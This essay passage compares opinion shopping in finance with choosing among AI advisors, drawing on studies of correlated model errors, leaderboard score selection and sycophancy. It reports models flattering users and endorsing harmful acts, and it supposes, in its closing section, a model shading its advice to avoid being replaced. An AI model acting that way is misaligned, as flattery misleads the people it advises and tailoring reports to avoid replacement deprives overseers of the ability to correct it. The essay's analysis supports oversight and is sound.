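Researchers have mostly measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 difficult questions with ten options each, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If each model had independently missed as many as 80 percent of the questions, we would expect all 37 to miss only about three of the same ones. On one question every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of the 37 did.

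Some of this overlap arises because even unrelated models get hard questions wrong. But some pairs of models overlap much more than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared one model from Google with one from the company Writer. On the questions that both got wrong, about 22 percent of the test, they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. If that pattern continues, shopping among the best models will help less than the calculation assuming independence suggests, and a second opinion from one of them will be less of a check.

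*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a more careful measure. Among the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The researchers run each question several times because a model's answer can vary. They also estimate how often other models would choose the same wrong answer, which helps separate questions that mislead models in general from mistakes peculiar to the pair.

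None of these tests asked models to approve a plan. Approval depends on how much risk seems acceptable, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right answer, so the figure for the manager's case is unknown. It is probably well above 10 percent and well below 52 percent.

### Publishing the best of many scores

AI developers can also choose among judgements of their own models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two unnamed models' answers and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and a high score is good publicity.

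*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had an undisclosed policy that let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. The private tests worked much like shadow ratings for bond issuers, because a developer could drop a disappointing score before the public knew about it.

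In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the scale such rankings normally use, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes against its rival. The researchers then submitted private versions to the real site and found that even a few brought large gains, including when the underlying models were identical or nearly identical.

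A gain like this can be partly real, since a developer that builds ten versions and releases the best one may have a better product. The bias arises because the developer publishes the same score it used to choose the version, and that score includes luck. If the scores are normally distributed, a best-of-ten gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in quality, and the rest depends on which visitors happened to vote. Testing the chosen version again with new votes and publishing only the new score would remove the part of the gain that comes from luck.

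A developer may also be able to choose the judge, since many tests now use one AI model to grade another's answers. Suppose two systems each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge shares 20 of the first system's mistakes but only five of the second's. The judge will mark 20 of the first system's wrong answers as correct and five of the second's, although the two systems are equally accurate. A developer that tried several judges could pick the one that shares the most errors with its system. This is an inference from the research on correlated mistakes, not a documented practice.

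Researchers who use AI judges can guard against the problem by comparing the judges' grades with human ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers from 11 models, including GPT-4o itself. They checked a sample of its grades against human grades and kept only the distinctions on which GPT-4o and the humans reliably agreed.

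### Models that learn to please

Rating agencies and auditors cater to clients because they could lose them. An AI model can come to cater to users without that incentive, because of how it is trained. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model becomes more agreeable. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

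Cheng and colleagues set out to measure how common it is. They gave the 11 models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do, then counted how often the answers endorsed the person's behaviour. The models did so 49 percent more often than humans. (The gap seems to be in percentage points. It matches the average gap across the three sets of questions, and in one of them the human rate was zero by design.)

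The set with a human rate of zero came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average. At that rate, if the models judged independently, someone in the wrong who asked two of them would have about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one that agreed.

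Another set contained statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47 percent of these, not counting answers that took no clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only about a fifth of the statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version gave themselves ratings about 25 percent higher for being in the right, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than people who talked to the critical version.

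In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported that, compared with participants given the critical version in this experiment, those given the flattering version rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the AI's ability 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. The two groups were about equally likely to describe their version as objective or fair.

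An issuer that drops a strict rating agency usually knows it is choosing leniency, but these participants seem not to have known they were doing so. People who return to whichever advisor seems most trustworthy could therefore end up with a lenient one without meaning to.

The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received AI advice and that the critical version was instructed to condemn the user. The experiments show that the two versions had different effects, but not whether a person would have been better off asking neither.

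### What people choose and what they do

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants talk briefly with each of three unlabelled AI systems in random order. One system affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user and offered counterarguments. Participants then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to.

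Participants chose the affirming system 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many participants, in other words, chose a conversation partner rather than the best source of advice. That is reasonable for someone who wants company, but it could mislead someone who then acts on the advice.

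*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. About 1,500 Americans each worked through ten of 30 decision problems, such as investing money, choosing how much to give a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then assigned them to decide alone or to discuss the problem with either an ordinary AI chatbot or a more flattering version.

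The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people on average moved away from their leanings after talking to it. Among those who decided alone, people who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices about one standard deviation apart. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. On problems with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings.

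The likely explanation is that the chatbot also raised points people had overlooked. When it called a user's choice sensible and then mentioned a drawback, the user still learned about the drawback.

The more flattering version mostly raised considerations that supported the user's leaning (77 percent), and people's choices ended up about as far apart as if they had decided alone. It reduced errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Yet it made people more confident in their answers than the ordinary chatbot did.

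These results suggest that someone who asks several advisors and keeps the most agreeable one may lose much of the benefit of advice and gain confidence anyway. This is an inference, because the researchers assigned the chatbots and nobody could keep asking until one agreed. Nobody in the experiment did noticeably worse with a flattering chatbot than with none. The researchers caution that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake, the kind of situation Cheng and colleagues studied.

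The two studies of preference also appear to disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less willing to use it again. But they compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, mostly on problems that could earn them money. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants compared agreement with neutrality and criticism, on personal problems. Both results fit the idea that people like some agreement and tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may already have settled near the level of sycophancy users prefer. They tested 54 other models and found no significant rise since 2024.

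People can also like an advisor without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person or without any advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

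### When competition helps the user

In theories of credit ratings, competition among agencies can make ratings less accurate, because an issuer with more agencies to choose from can find a higher rating. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition among AI advisors can instead help the user, even if every advisor is biased.

They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose that drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 8. Each company cares about the patient but also gains 5 units if the doctor prescribes its own drug:

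| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Value to company A | 11 | 8 |
| Value to company B | 6 | 13 |
| Average of the two companies | 8.5 | 10.5 |

Neither company wants quite what the doctor wants. But the average of their interests is the patient's benefit plus 2.5, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted sum of the advisors' interests comes close to the user's interest in this way:

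user's utility ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

Each U is one advisor's utility, the weights w are zero or more, and c is a constant. This condition is easier to meet when the advisors' biases differ more.

In the simplest version of the argument, each company builds a system and commits to it. The doctor tests all the systems and uses the one that would lead to the best decisions on average. Suppose every system steered doctors toward drug A. Company B would then get 6, when it could get 13 by offering an honest system, which the doctor would choose because it leads to better decisions. More generally, if the user is doing worse than they would with an honest advisor, the weighted sum of the advisors' interests is also lower than it could be. At least one company is then losing out and has a reason to offer the honest system, so a market in which every advisor misleads the user cannot last.

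The result depends on assumptions that do not hold in the ratings market:

| | Competing AI advisors in the model | Credit rating agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What the client wants | The best decision | A high grade |
| When the expert commits | Before the client chooses it | Often after negotiating with the client |
| How the client chooses | By testing each expert over many cases | After seeing the grade for this deal |
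| Experts' biases | Different enough to offset each other | Mostly toward the issuer |

The most important difference is probably what the client wants. A doctor who loses by prescribing the wrong drug has a strong reason to choose an honest advisor. The manager who needs a colleague's consent to skip the backup is more like a bond issuer, because he wants an approval to show someone else. More competition among AI advisors would give him more chances to get one.

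Sycophancy may also break the assumption about biases. Suppose the doctor is already inclined to prescribe drug A, and both companies gain 5 units when users follow their own inclinations, because satisfied users come back. Both companies then value drug A at 11 and drug B at 8. Because they are biased in the same direction, no weighted sum of their interests gives the patient's benefit, and neither gains by correcting the doctor. This example is inferred from the model's logic and does not appear in the paper. It would not apply if users chose advisors by how well the advice turned out, but the studies of preference suggest that many choose by how the advice feels.

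Collina and colleagues supported their main assumption with simulations. They had a model rate ethical dilemmas and films, then created up to 100 variants by rewording its instructions. A weighted mixture of the variants matched the target ratings better than any single variant. Real models may vary less in this way, since many share the same mistakes.

A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), covers the case in which many users with different goals choose among the same advisors. Competition still serves every user well, under a condition much like the earlier one, if each developer can adapt its model to each user. But if each developer must offer everyone the same model, in some cases no advisor reveals anything useful. A developer may withhold information because some users would act on it in ways the developer dislikes, and the other users lose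 it too. Personalisation helps in these theoretical models because users judge an advisor by the decisions it leads to. Where users reward flattery, the same ability to adapt could make advisors more sycophantic.

### Which remedies carry over

Conclusions about how finance's remedies for opinion shopping would work on AI advisors are largely inference. A record of every consultation looks like the most promising remedy for selection. In the example of the manager whose advisors approve 80 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones, colleagues who see a single approval will think the plan is probably good. If they can see that six other advisors refused, they should conclude that it is probably bad, because one approval in seven tries is about 1,000 times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one. If the advisors shared mistakes, the ratio would be smaller but would still strongly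 favor the conclusion that the plan is bad.

An employer can log what staff ask AI models through its accounts and every request its software sends them automatically, but it can't see what a manager asks on his own phone. The manager could use his phone to find out which model or wording produces an approval, then use only that one on the company's account. Similarly, a company can leave its auditor before there is a dispute to report.

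Another option is to commit to the advisor, the wording of the question and the number of answers before anyone sees a result. The teams led by Cheng, Ibrahim and Conlon did something similar when they preregistered their experiments by publishing their plans in advance. The question should also leave out the answer the person hopes for. Conlon and Schwardmann's suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning, and the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning.

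Fixing the advisor in advance would prevent the manager from choosing among answers, but he could still choose a lenient advisor. A company could reduce that risk by testing each candidate on past plans whose results it knows. Similarly, the doctor in the model by Collina and colleagues judges each advisor over many cases before she relies on it.

Rotating AI advisors, as companies rotate auditors, seems to offer little benefit. An AI model has no future fees from one client to protect, as an audit firm does, and its developer wants to please users in general. Switching from one sycophantic model to another every few months would leave the sycophancy in place and give the user another chance to choose a model that agrees. Auditor rotation is also supposed to keep auditors from growing too close to their clients, but with AI the closeness may be on the user's side. In a three-week study by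 Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by an affirming AI system, although the researchers erased its memory after every conversation.

Starting a new conversation might be more useful than switching to another AI system. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model.

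A company could also ask several advisors and show all their answers to the person making the decision. If each advisor approves 10 percent of bad plans and their mistakes are independent, a manager who can pick the most favorable of three answers would get 27 percent of bad plans approved. Requiring at least two approvals out of three would reduce that to 2.8 percent. If half of each model's mistakes were shared by all the models, as in the earlier example, the rate under this rule would be about 6 percent, and adding more advisors could not bring it below 5 percent. The company should therefore prefer models that fail in different ways, even if one of them is slightly less accurate. Each model should also answer before it sees the others' answers, for the same reason that joint auditors should reach their conclusions separately.

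Someone other than the manager could also choose the advisor. This would work best where a plan cannot go ahead without that advisor's approval, because otherwise the manager could ignore the advisor and consult another. Assignment alone may not be enough, since the Gujarat experiment never tested it without the other safeguards. An AI version of the experiment's repeat measurements would be to mix plans with known flaws in with the real ones and count how many of the flawed plans the advisor approves. Assigning an advisor would not help much if every available model had learned to please its users.

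### An advisor that is easy to replace

Several remedies in finance, such as South Korea's designated auditors, work by making the auditor harder to dismiss. Applying them directly to AI advisors would be dangerous, because whoever oversees an AI system needs to be able to correct it or switch it off at once if it gives harmful advice or behaves unexpectedly. A rule that protected an honest but unwelcome advisor would also protect a defective one, and the overseer may not know at first which kind it has. Audit firms are safer to leave in place because they answer to courts and professional regulators.

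A company can reduce the conflict by letting an overseer replace an AI advisor at any time but not hide its advice. The old system's answers would stay on record with the reason for the change. The company could also keep the overseer separate from the person who needs approval, so that a manager cannot replace the system that reviews his plan. This separation is impossible when someone asks a chatbot about a personal problem, because the same person wants the advice, chooses the advisor and lives with the result.

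If the overseer must stay free to replace the advisor, the advisor and its developer have a duty not to court selection. This is a normative argument, not an experimental finding. It would require developers to train models on whether their advice was sound, with less weight on whether users liked it at the time, and to test for sycophancy before release. Cheng and colleagues have called for such audits, according to Scientific American.

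Conlon and Schwardmann ran a test simple enough for outsiders to repeat. They sent each of their 54 additional models the same 30 problems twice, with the user leaning the opposite way the second time, and counted the arguments on each side. An impartial advisor should raise much the same arguments both times, but every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

For the AI system, the duty would mean giving the same advice whether or not that advice made the overseer more likely to keep the system. None of these studies tested whether models change their advice to avoid being replaced. A model that did so would be catering in the full sense. It would also undermine the overseer's power to replace it, because an overseer who received only agreeable reports would see no reason to use that power.
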